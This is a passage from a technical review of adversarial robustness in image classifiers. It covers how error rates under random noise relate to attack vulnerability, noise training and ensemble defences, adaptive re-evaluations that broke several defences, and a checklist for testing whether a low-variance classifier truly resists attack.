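PGD-20 almost always succeeds, but perturbations biased towards the direction it finds cause errors only 5.3% of the time at the reference κ. Rossolini concludes that PGD mostly exploits very narrow sets of directions.

However, a flat boundary would also produce a low risk. At the reference κ, the perturbations are still about 87 degrees from the attack direction, so a perturbation of length 1.0 moves the image only about 0.05 in that direction. If the attack pointed straight at a flat boundary, a risk of 0.053 would mean that about 5% of the images had an error within 0.05. At κ = 68, the angle is still 80 degrees, yet a quarter of the perturbations cause errors. Random noise very rarely comes that close to a given direction in 150,528 dimensions, but the errors don't have to be in a narrow cone around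 the attack.

The differences in risk between attacks partly reflect their directions, since every attack that pointed straight at a flat boundary would have the same risk. PGD-20's lower risk suggests that it often points less directly at the nearest large region of errors, possibly because it keeps raising the loss until the perturbation reaches its full length instead of stopping at the nearest boundary.

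Rossolini also ranked images by directional risk and compared this ranking with the one for unbiased noise. The rank correlation was high at small κ but fell sharply as κ grew, so the images with the most errors under pure noise are not reliably those with the most errors under nearly adversarial noise. This is weak evidence against using noise to rank inputs. Many images have a risk of 0 under unbiased noise and close to 1 at high κ, which leaves little difference to rank them by, and 256 draws are too few to separate images whose error rates are well below 1%. The comparison is also between two kinds of noise rather than between noise and adversarial distance.

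At κ = 5, the images with high directional risk were mostly ones the network had classified with low confidence, and confident predictions were largely unaffected. At κ = 20, the high-risk group began to include more confident predictions, especially for ResNet-50, and at κ = 50 it included many. Rossolini therefore suggests that confidence may help identify inputs at risk from random disturbances, even though it is unreliable against attacks.

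This can be true despite the weak correlation that Han and colleagues found, because high-risk images can mostly have low confidence even if most low-confidence images are not at high risk. The networks, data and noise also differed. An experimenter who finds that confidence predicts the noise error rate on their own classifier has less reason to expect noise to add information beyond confidence.

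#### Images with known difficulty

The answer may also depend on how the classifier was trained. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) generated drawings of curves and trained a ResNet-34 to recognise whether a curve crosses itself. Because they controlled how each drawing was made, they could estimate how much the curve would have to change before the correct answer changed. The network reached 98.75% accuracy after training on 66 million drawings, but an L2 attack of length 0.15 reduced this to 12.86%.

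The network's ordinary errors were mostly on drawings close to the true boundary between the classes, but the attack succeeded on easy and difficult drawings alike. For a network trained on noisy drawings, the remaining adversarial errors were mostly on difficult drawings. A property that predicts vulnerability for one network may therefore fail to predict it for another trained on the same task. Experimenters therefore have to test a noise statistic on the classifier they intend to use.

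The evidence supports using the error rate under noise as a rough guide to adversarial distance when comparing inputs. Ford and colleagues provide the strongest evidence. No one has tested whether the error rate is a better guide than the clean margin and gradient, and there is less support for using variance alone.

### Comparing models

Ford and colleagues found that both adversarial training and noise training increased the average adversarial distance and the average noise level σ that causes a 1% error rate. Both methods therefore improve on ordinary training by either measure. Which method is better depends on the measure, because noise training had the larger effect on σ and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

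The same reversal appears in their tests with shot noise, which resembles the grain in photographs taken in low light. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over five strengths of this noise was 59.3% after ordinary training, 82.8% after adversarial training and 91.8% after training on Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.1. The noise-trained network was the most accurate under noise, but Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training protected better against attacks.

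On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network resisted small attacks better than an ordinary one but was less accurate under noise. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. With pepper noise, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%.

The likely reason is that the network had learned to compare each pixel with a threshold. Suppose it treats every value below 0.5 as black. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't turn a black pixel white, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels over the threshold. A model can therefore have a high error rate on noisy images and still resist small L-infinity attacks.

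Ford and colleagues also tested several published ImageNet defences that attacks had already broken, including JPEG compression, pixel deflection and random resizing. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have raised doubts about them before anyone designed a stronger attack. But because all of these defences had failed, the result can't show how often a noise test would wrongly reject a defence that works, as it would have done with the MNIST network.

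#### How much control an attacker needs

In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2022) measure adversarial sparsity, a quantity between the noise error rate and robust accuracy. For L2 attacks, they choose a random direction and use PGD within a restricted range of angles to find how far the attacker has to turn from that direction to cause an error. Adversarial sparsity is the average of this angle, in radians, over 100 random directions. A larger angle means errors are harder to reach from a random starting direction.

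For L-infinity attacks, the test first shifts every input number up or down at random by the full limit. It then measures how many of these shifts the attacker must control to succeed. The attacker needed to control about 57 of the 3,072 numbers on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and more than 200 on adversarially trained networks.

With an L2 perturbation limit of 0.5, the sparsity, measured as an angle, was 0.180 radians for the ordinary network and between 0.515 and 0.590 for eleven adversarially trained ones. If the boundary is flat, sparsity contains the same information as the adversarial distance d. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest route to the boundary, so the attacker has to turn by about arcsin(d/0.5). An angle of 0.180 then corresponds to a distance of 0.09.

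Sparsity clearly separates ordinary from adversarially trained networks, but it says little about which adversarially trained network is better. Olivier and Raj note that the two measures are not well correlated among these networks, and their published figures show how much the choice of models matters:

| Models compared in L2 | Pearson correlation with robust accuracy | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
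| Eleven adversarially trained networks and one ordinary network | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| The eleven adversarially trained networks | 0.19 | 0.16 |

One undefended network produces almost all of the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For L-infinity attacks, τ among the eleven adversarially trained networks is −0.62, so networks with higher robust accuracy tend to have lower sparsity.

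This happens partly because Olivier and Raj average the sparsity only over images that an attack can break. They suggest that better training first protects the images that were already hardest to attack, which leaves the easier ones in the average. The flat-boundary formula points to a similar effect in L2. If the distances of the vulnerable images are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, their average angle is π/2 − 1, or about 0.57, regardless of how many images are vulnerable. Anyone comparing models by a noise statistic should therefore average it over the same images for every model.

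Sparsity can also reveal partial protection that robust accuracy alone would miss. Attacks reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with JPEG compression to zero, but the number of L-infinity shifts that an attacker had to control rose from 57 to 81. In L2, sparsity fell slightly, from 0.180 to 0.161. JPEG compression thus made some L-infinity attacks harder but did not stop a strong attacker.

#### Larger comparisons

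Rossolini's results allow a small comparison of four ImageNet networks, all with ordinary pretrained weights. For FGSM attacks of L2 length 1.0, the figures were:

| Network | Attack success | Directional risk at the reference κ |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.0% | 0.181 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 0.117 |
| WideResNet-101 | 73.2% | 0.094 |
| ViT-B | 40.4% | 0.062 |

The two rankings agree completely, but random rankings of four models would match one time in 24. The directional risk also isn't independent of the attack, because it is measured along the attack's direction.

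The largest relevant collection is *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 models across seven datasets and 13 training methods. It measures both accuracy under random perturbations and robust accuracy under four attacks. In most cases, adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness more than methods designed to reduce errors under noise, though those methods kept higher accuracy on clean images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a model to resist attacks generally also makes it robust to noise, but not the other way round.

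Olivier and Raj report that Robey and colleagues found in 2022 that robustness to noise and robustness to attack were largely uncorrelated. The choice of models can explain much of this disagreement. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks, tested together, tend to show a positive correlation because adversarial training improves both measures. Adding networks trained for noise weakens the correlation because they do well under noise but less well under attack.

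When comparing models, a high error rate under noise is therefore a reasonable warning sign of adversarial vulnerability, with exceptions such as the MNIST network. A low error rate is poor evidence that a model resists attacks, especially if the developer trained it on noise. The same caution applies to prediction variance, for which no comparable test was found.

The public PRBench leaderboard could support a better test. Researchers could calculate rank correlations separately for each dataset and training method, and add variance measurements for the same models. They would need to choose σ carefully, because uniform noise within an L-infinity limit of 8/255 has a standard deviation of only 0.018 per input value and may cause too few errors to separate the stronger models.

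## Lowering variance with noise training and ensembles

Lowering prediction variance under input noise may be worthwhile when building a model, even if that variance is a poor way to rank finished models. Developers can lower it by training a network on noisy inputs or by averaging the outputs of several networks.

### Noise training as a gradient penalty

Noise training adds fresh random noise to every training image on each pass through the data. For a single output f(x) with target t, the average squared error under noise equals the squared error of the noise-averaged output plus the variance of the output under noise, as in the bias-variance decomposition. Noise training with squared error therefore penalizes this variance directly, for noise of any size.

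Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this does to a network when the noise is small. Let g be the gradient of f at x, and let C be the sum of the curvatures of f over all input directions. To second order in σ, the variance is σ²|g|², and the noise shifts the average output by ½σ²C. Substituting both gives

E[(f(x + ε) − t)²] ≈ (f(x) − t)² + σ²|g|² + σ²(f(x) − t)C

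The last term can be negative, so it could reward curvature instead of penalizing it. Bishop shows that this term is negligible once a sufficiently flexible network has reached its best fit. The output then differs from the average target for that input by an amount proportional to σ², so the last term is proportional to σ⁴. (He prints the term with an extra factor of one half, which doesn't affect the argument.) This leaves the ordinary error plus σ²|g|², a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. To order σ², the penalty equals the input-noise variance.

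Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, reach the same result by assuming that the network fits its training targets exactly, so f(x) − t is zero. Bishop assumes only that f(x) is close to the average target for x. Both derivations stop at second order, and *Wasserstein Diffusion Tikhonov Regularization* (2019) notes that the equivalence is formally valid only for small noise.

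### What noise training leaves unpenalized

When the noise is small, a network can keep strong curvature with almost no penalty. In the earlier example, a sloped margin and a curved one had the same variance at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.01, the curved margin has a hundredth of the variance of the sloped one, although its adversarial distance is less than a third as long. *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (2011) shows that noise can produce a penalty on the squared size of the Hessian when the model is trained with a suitably chosen regularized objective, but not when the objective is unregularized.

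Training with larger noise penalizes curvature, but it barely penalizes fast ripples because they add almost nothing to the variance. The gradient masking they cause can therefore remain after noise training, whereas a direct penalty on the gradient would suppress the ripples.

Cross-entropy adds another gap. For a network that gives the correct one of two classes a probability p, Bishop's penalty is ½σ²|∇p|²/(p(1 − p)). If s is the score that the network converts into p, then ∇p = p(1 − p)∇s, and the penalty becomes

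½σ² p(1 − p)|∇s|²

Suppose the score s is linear in the input, with a value of 4.6 and a gradient of length 10. The adversarial distance is then 0.46. Doubling the score also doubles its gradient, so the distance stays the same, but p(1 − p) falls so much that the penalty shrinks by a factor of about 24. A network can therefore lower the penalty by becoming more confident, without moving its decision boundary.

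Noise training also depends on which errors the noise happens to hit. Over 100 passes through the data, the network trains on only 100 noisy copies of each image, so it will probably never train on an error that noise hits once in 10,000 draws.

The direction of the noise also matters. Jacobsen and colleagues assume that real data lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and they restrict the noise to directions along that surface. This improved accuracy on new data when the surface was highly curved. Their derivation shows that it penalizes only the part of the gradient along the surface. An attacker can move inputs off the surface, so ordinary Gaussian noise, which penalizes every direction equally, seems safer for a developer concerned with attacks.

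The experiments are consistent with partial protection. Ford and colleagues found that average adversarial distances were longer after noise training, but a simple attack still succeeded on nearly all images against the noise-trained networks of Sutton and colleagues.

### Averaging correlated networks

Suppose that K networks each have a margin with variance s² under input noise, and that every pair of margins has a correlation of ρ across the same noisy copies. The variance of the average margin is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

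[Ks² + K(K − 1)ρs²]/K² = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Bashivan and colleagues consider only the case ρ = 0. With any positive correlation, the variance can't fall below ρs², however many networks the developer adds.

The gradient of the averaged network obeys the same formula. Let the K gradients have equal length G, and let ρ now be the cosine of the angle between any two of them, known as their cosine similarity. The dot product of two different gradients is then ρG², and the squared length of the average gradient is

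[KG² + K(K − 1)ρG²]/K² = G²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If the margins are linear, both meanings of ρ give the same number. Noise ε changes the margin of network i by g_i·ε, so the covariance of two margins is σ²g_i·g_j. Dividing by the variance σ²G² gives the cosine similarity of g_i and g_j. Averaging the networks then reduces the responses to noise and to the best attack by the same factor.

For K = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so the standard deviation of the margin falls to √0.55 = 0.74 of its value for one network. If the margin itself is unchanged, the adversarial distance grows by a factor of 1/0.74 = 1.35. The table lists this factor for other cases.

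| Number of networks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.41 | 1.05 |

Lowering the correlation helps far more than adding networks, which is why most research on ensemble defences tries to make the members diverse.

Averaging can also increase the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, the most probable wrong class. If the members have different closest rivals, averaging lowers each rival's probability, so the ensemble's margin is at least the average of the members' margins. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents a training method that encourages such differences. For example, suppose three networks each give the correct class a probability of 0.7 and give 0.1 to each of three wrong classes, with no overlap.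 The average gives each of the nine wrong classes 0.033, and the margin grows from 0.6 to 0.67.

### Perturbations that transfer between members

When the correlation ρ is positive, each member's gradient is the sum of a component that all members share, of length √ρ·G, and a component of its own. If the individual components are at right angles to each other, averaging largely cancels them but doesn't shrink the shared component. An attacker who moves the input against the shared component lowers every member's margin at once.

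This explains why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one network also fools another. In the linear case, moving against the first network's gradient lowers the second network's margin ρ times as fast as the first network's. If the two margins are equal, the perturbation must be 1/ρ times as long to fool both networks.

An ensemble can look safer than it is when attacks transfer poorly between its members, so testing transfer can't replace attacking the ensemble itself. With three networks and ρ = 0.2, a perturbation made for one member has to be five times as long to fool another, but an attack aimed at the average needs to be only 1.46 times as long as an attack on a single network.

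Training can push the gradients so far apart that their average is near zero. The linear formula then gives a very large adversarial distance, but curvature changes the gradients as the input moves, so they may no longer cancel a short distance away. *LOTOS* (2024) describes work from 2021 that therefore also tries to limit how quickly the gradients change, and reports that this work outperformed earlier methods.

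### Early ensemble defences and their re-evaluation

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They drew 100 test images, discarded those the classifier got wrong, and searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that defeated the complete defence. They used adaptive attacks, each designed for the defence it targeted.

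One ensemble combined three separately published detectors of adversarial examples and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation had to grow from 0.11 without a defence to 0.18 with all three detectors. Perturbations made to evade one detector often evaded the others too:

| Detector that the attack targeted | Evaded Gong's | Evaded Metzen's | Evaded Feinman's |
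|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Another defence combined a general digit classifier with specialists for subsets of the digits, on the theory that no attack could fool all of them. On MNIST, He and colleagues found perturbations that made every relevant member agree on a wrong digit of the researchers' choice. These perturbations had an average length of 2.50, 81% more than for a single network.

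The last defence, feature squeezing, compares the predictions on an image, a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours. On CIFAR-10, the average adversarial perturbation was 0.601 against the combination but 0.945 against colour reduction alone. Adding a check shouldn't make a defence easier to beat, so the attack on colour reduction probably missed shorter perturbations. Even so, the perturbations were short enough to show that the combinations offered little protection.

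In 2019, Pang and colleagues jointly trained three ResNet-20 networks to differ from one another. Under a PGD attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.01, this ensemble had 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. Its accuracy on clean images was also slightly higher, although each member did worse on its own. Attacks also transferred less well between the members.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, suspected that the attacks in the original evaluation had stopped too early. Pang and colleagues had given PGD only ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released networks at the same limit and strengthened the attack in stages:

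| Attack | Accuracy of the diverse ensemble |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Adding an attack that follows the decision boundary | 5% |
| Repeating that attack | 0% |

The limit of 0.01 is less than a third of the usual 8/255, so the diverse ensemble had no measurable robustness even to small perturbations.

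They also broke two other ensembles on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.031. In one, each member learned a different way of dividing the classes into two groups, and the pattern of answers identified the class. They cut its accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5% by removing a numerically unstable step from the attack's calculation and repeating the attack. The other, called EMPIR, took a majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision. A simple attack on the average of their probabilities reduced its accuracy to 1.5%. Tramèr and colleagues say the benefits of the underlying ideas need much stronger tests, but caution that such results don't prove the ideas worthless.

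They did not retest the method from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019), which penalizes cosine similarity between the members' gradients. Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed protection only against black-box attacks that transfer from a substitute model. In their experiments, the attacker knew the architecture and training data and built the attacks on a separately trained ensemble of five networks. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.03, the strongest of five such attacks reduced accuracy to 8.6% for an ordinary ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks and to 50.0% for a diversity-trained one. At a limit of 0.09, the accuracies were 3.2% and 11.7%. Diversity training lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%.

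This is evidence that misaligned gradients hinder transfer, but it doesn't show how well the ensemble resists an attacker who can compute its gradients. Kariyappa and Qureshi also trained the diverse ensembles partly on noisy images and don't mention doing so for the ordinary ones, so some of the gain may come from noise training.

Other results were also mixed. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that ensembles with more diverse gradients were more robust, but *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) found that ensembles based on transformed images were less robust to adaptive attacks than expected.

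### Randomized ensembles

Some ensembles add randomness so that an attacker can't know exactly which computation will classify the input. A recent example, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of one network. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* tested it on 100 images with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. The defence was 61.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, close to what its developers had reported.

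The evaluators then replaced the unusual rule for combining predictions with a plain average, attacked that version and applied the resulting perturbations to the real defence. With 500-step PGD, this lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 13.6% under the best combination of attacks, compared with 47.9% under AutoAttack. The randomness had made the loss surface so spiky that ordinary gradients were of little use, and averaging removed much of this problem.

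Randomness can provide a guarantee when the noise is large enough. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, studied a classifier that adds fresh Gaussian noise to each input before predicting. They proved that an L2 attack of length r can raise its error probability by at most

2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1

This limit is 38 percentage points when r equals σ. It holds for any underlying network because it depends only on how much the noise around the original input overlaps with the noise around the attacked one. The guarantee is useful only if the network is accurate on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues combined over 82% accuracy on clean images with a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against L2 attacks of length 0.5.

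Another approach is to pick one ensemble member at random for each prediction. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies people who alter their data to obtain a favourable decision. It proves that, under certain conditions, choosing randomly between two classifiers can beat using any single fixed one. The benefit is greatest when both are accurate and people can alter their data enough to deceive either one but not both.

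These conditions needn't hold for attacks on images. Suppose two networks have linear margins of equal size, the same adversarial distance, and gradients at right angles. An attack 1.2 times as long as that distance can fool either network but not both, so it succeeds half the time against a network chosen at random. It fails against the average of the two networks, which withstands attacks up to 1.41 times that distance.

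### Diversity in recent work

The theoretical case for diversity is strongest if the members fail independently. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers a majority vote of models chosen from a large set with nearly equal accuracy. It proves that if the models fail independently, the vote's failure rate falls exponentially with the number of models, and it gives similar bounds for correlated failures. For example, if an attacked input has a 30% chance of fooling each model, independently of the rest, a vote of 11 models fails about 8% of the time and a vote of 25 fails less than 2% of the time.

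An attacker who knows the models can make them fail together. Even if 11 linear models have equal margins and gradients at right angles, one perturbation can fool six of them, and so change the majority vote, if it is √6 ≈ 2.4 times as long as the perturbation needed to fool one model. The ensemble is harder to fool than a single model, but the required length grows only with the square root of the number of models that must be fooled, not exponentially.

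*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports mixed results for systems that detect network intrusions. One study found that voting ensembles did not necessarily withstand attacks better than single models, while another found an improvement. The paper attributes such differences to the choice of models in the ensemble, their diversity, the attack and the evaluation method.

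On images, the better recent results come from ensembles that also use adversarial training. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares several such methods on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.031. The paper's method, CEAT, trains each member to change its output less under attack, with extra weight on images on which the other members disagree. The table shows two settings of CEAT and four earlier methods, including ADP (Pang and colleagues) and GAL (Kariyappa and Qureshi).

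| Method | What it encourages | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | Misaligned gradients | 79.6% | 34.7% |
| ADP | Different wrong-class predictions | 84.2% | 36.1% |
| TRS | Misaligned and smooth gradients | 80.4% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | Different non-robust features | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| CEAT, favouring clean accuracy | Correcting other members' errors | 89.1% | 46.7% |
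| CEAT, favouring robustness | Correcting other members' errors | 85.7% | 51.8% |

Adding CEAT's penalty, which makes each member steadier under attack, also raised GAL to 44.2% and ADP to 43.0%. These two methods rely most directly on making members disagree, and they scored lowest without the penalty.

However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of diversity. Li and colleagues trained GAL, ADP and TRS with one optimizer shared by all members, but gave each member its own in DVERGE and CEAT. Every method in the table is also an ensemble, so the scores don't show how much of the robustness a single adversarially trained network would have achieved.

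## Checking that a low-variance classifier resists attack

Tramèr and colleagues broke ensembles that had looked robust in their original evaluations. A developer who has lowered a classifier's variance could likewise overestimate its robustness, because the same change may have made the gradients less useful to attacks. If an attack finds few errors, the classifier may have few errors near the tested inputs, or the attack may have missed them.

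### The checks in order

Before testing the defence, the evaluator should run the attack on an ordinary network with the same architecture. A working attack at the usual limits reduces such a network's accuracy to nearly 0%. If it doesn't, the code or the settings are wrong, and the attack's results on the defended network can't show whether the defence works.

The next step is to run several attacks that work in different ways, because variants of PGD tend to fail together. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers that read ballots, describes a ResNet-20 on which all three iterative gradient attacks showed signs of gradient masking when they used the cross-entropy loss. One common cause is that this loss is almost flat for confident, correct predictions. Repeating the attack with a margin-based loss avoids this, and if accuracy then falls a lot, the first attack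 had stalled.

The evaluator then takes the worst result for each input rather than the lowest average accuracy across attacks. Suppose one attack leaves 30% of the test images correctly classified and another leaves 25%. If every image that withstands the second attack also withstands the first, the robust accuracy is at most 25%. If no image withstands both, it is zero. This rule needs care with randomized classifiers, which sometimes err by chance. A classifier that errs on an unattacked image 5% of the time has a 92% chance of erring at least once in 50 tries. The evaluator should therefore choose the perturbation using one set of random draws and measure the accuracy on fresh draws.

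The next check compares gradient-based attacks with black-box attacks. A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, plus the gradients. If the black-box attack finds more errors, either the gradients are misleading or the white-box attack's settings are poor. The white-box attack normally finds more, but this doesn't prove that the gradients are sound, because black-box attacks can be weak too, especially on large images. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and proposes several metrics for it that take little compute, so a moderate gap between the two attacks also deserves attention.

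The evaluator should also enlarge the perturbation limit until accuracy reaches zero. A larger limit only adds options for the attacker, so the true robust accuracy can't rise. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L-infinity limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier then gives them all the same label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is at most 10%. On CIFAR-10, an L2 limit of 28 has the same effect. At an L-infinity limit of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, and the true robust accuracy is zero for any classifier that predicts more than one class. If the measured accuracy levels off above these values, the attack is failing. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, for example, an attack that adds momentum to the gradient steps left one version of the ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy at a limit of 255/255.

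If the classifier uses any randomness, the attack should average the gradient over many random draws at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). A large fall in accuracy means the randomness was hiding errors. If accuracy hardly changes, the randomness may be too weak to matter. In 2022 Gao, Shumailov and colleagues showed that most defences that randomly transform the input are not random enough to withstand even standard PGD.

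Averaging gradients can also make an attack fail when a successful one exists. In the earlier example of a random choice between two linear networks with gradients at right angles, an attack 1.2 times as long as the adversarial distance succeeds half the time if it aims at one network. If it instead follows the average gradient, it lowers each margin by only 1.2/√2 ≈ 0.85 of the amount needed and never succeeds. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* makes a similar case against common PGD-based attacks on such classifiers and develops an attack designed for them.

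The final check is to adapt the attack to the defence. The evaluator looks for the component that makes the attack difficult, then removes it, replaces it with something smoother, or attacks a simpler copy of the network. The resulting perturbations count only if they also fool the complete, unmodified classifier. If they do, the earlier estimate of robust accuracy was too high. If several well-designed attacks all leave about the same accuracy and the other checks show nothing odd, the estimate is more credible, though still an upper bound.

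### Kernel average pooling

The network layer that Bashivan and colleagues introduced with their argument about variance is a good case for these checks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, or kernels, over an image. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. Kernel average pooling (KAP) follows the convolution and replaces each channel with the average of that channel and its neighbours in the layer's ordering. For a window of K channels, where K is odd, the pooled value at each position is

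ȳ(j) = (1/K) Σ y(i), summed over the K channels i nearest to j

Ordinary average pooling blurs an image by averaging nearby positions. KAP leaves positions alone and averages different features at the same position.

In an ordinary layer, the order of the channels is arbitrary, and neighbouring filters may detect unrelated things. KAP changes this during training. Each filter influences the loss only through the K pooled channels that include it, so its training signal is

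∂L/∂y(i) = (1/K) Σ ∂L/∂ȳ(j), summed over the K pooled channels j nearest to i

Two adjacent filters share K − 1 of the K terms in this sum. With a window of three and independent terms of equal size, the correlation between training signals is 2/3 for adjacent filters and 1/3 for filters two places apart. The filters also receive the same image patches, so training moves neighbours in similar directions and forms groups of similar filters. Bashivan and colleagues regard these groups as ensembles inside the network.

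The filters' similarity limits how much averaging them reduces input noise. In the first layer, the correlation between two filters' responses to independent Gaussian noise in the pixels equals the cosine similarity of their weights. By the correlated-average formula, averaging three filters with a cosine similarity of 0.9 lowers the standard deviation of the response by only 3%. Noise in the image reaches all the filters at once, so averaging removes much less of it than it would of noise that arose separately in each channel.

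Another reason to doubt the comparison with bagging is that convolution followed by pooling, with nothing nonlinear between them, equals a single convolution whose filters are averages of the original ones. An ordinary network of the same size could compute exactly the same function, so pooling in this arrangement can change only which function training finds.

Bashivan and colleagues also trained the KAP networks with noise, which by itself penalizes variance under input noise. Any test of the pooling therefore needs a comparison with a noise-trained network that lacks the pooling, and they include one.

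### What AutoAttack found that PGD missed

The revised version of the paper, from May 2023, gives results on CIFAR-10 at an L2 limit of 1.0, twice the usual one. A KAP network trained with noise at σ = 0.1 kept 63.07% accuracy under PGD. Under AutoAttack it kept far less:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Noise training without pooling | 7.05% |
| Noise training with KAP, σ = 0.1 | 19.44% |
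| Adversarial training, stopped early | 36.75% |
| TRADES | 49.64% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the output under attack. Early stopping ends adversarial training before the network overfits its training images.

Most of the fall from 63.07% comes from errors that a black-box attack can find. SQUARE alone reduced the KAP network's accuracy to 20.1%, so the network classified at least 43% of the test images correctly under PGD but not under SQUARE. A random search that uses only the network's scores shouldn't do so much better than an attack with access to the whole network. A badly configured PGD could explain some of the gap, but AutoAttack's two self-adjusting versions of PGD don't seem to have helped much either. Accuracy under all four attacks together was 19.44%, so the other three added less than 1% of the test images to those that SQUARE broke.

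The noise-trained network without pooling shows the normal pattern. Its accuracy was 34.64% under SQUARE and 7.05% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks broke a further 28% of the images. Those attacks added almost nothing against the KAP network, which strongly suggests that it masks its gradients.

Under AutoAttack, pooling appears to add 12 percentage points of accuracy over noise training alone. That gain may not be real, because the two figures depend on attacks of different strength. Gradient attacks largely determined the result without pooling, while SQUARE determined the result with it. Against SQUARE, the network with pooling (KAP) did more than 14 points worse than the one without. As a rough guess, the KAP network's accuracy would fall to only about 4% if better gradient attacks could break the same share of the inputs that survive SQUARE in both networks.

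To find out, an evaluator could attack a copy of the KAP network with smoother gradients, for example by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The attack could also start from perturbations made for the noise-trained network without pooling. Reporting the accuracy after each stage of AutoAttack would show how many images the gradient attacks caused the network to misclassify before SQUARE began. Until then, 19.44% is best treated as an upper limit. Even if that figure is accurate, it is 17 points below early-stopped adversarial training and 30 below TRADES.

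Neither the main text nor the appendices report the variance of predictions or losses under input noise. The closest measurements are the distributions of internal activations and the sizes of their shifts for a single image. The paper therefore doesn't show that pooling lowered the variance discussed in its opening argument, or that networks with lower variance were harder to attack.

### Adding noise to adversarial examples

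Bashivan and colleagues also added random noise to adversarial examples and classified them again. The last column below gives a lower limit on the share of errors that the noise corrected, calculated by assuming that the noise made no right answers wrong.

| Network | Accuracy before the noise | Accuracy after the noise | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training with KAP | 21.7% | 67.3% | At least 58% |
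| Adversarial training, stopped early | 37.6% | 50.6% | At least 21% |
| Noise training without pooling | 6.1% | 24.4% | At least 19% |

If the boundary is flat, noise returns an adversarial example to the correct side less than half the time, because the example starts on the wrong side and noise is equally likely to push it either way. A corrected share of 58% is therefore too high for a flat boundary, and suggests that many of the errors lie in narrow regions or behind boundaries that curve around them. The shares for the other two networks are consistent with flat boundaries. For instance, a flat boundary about 0.84σ from each example would produce a share of 20%.

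The contrast may partly reflect the attacks used. SQUARE stops as soon as it causes an error, so its adversarial examples lie barely over the boundary. Noise corrects almost half of such examples even if the boundary is flat. A gradient attack that keeps raising the loss can push examples much further past the boundary. If SQUARE produced most of the adversarial examples for the KAP network, noise would correct more of them regardless of the shape of the error regions. Comparing examples misclassified by the same margin would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of that shape.

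A classifier with low variance can still have narrow error regions that an attacker can reach. Like the sliver in the disc example, these regions add little to the noise error rate or to the variance around the original image. The recovery to 67.3% should not count as robust accuracy, because the attack was not designed to handle the noise. Against a classifier that always adds noise, an attacker would average gradients over the noise and look for a wider error region or go further into the one already found.

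### Masked gradients without randomness

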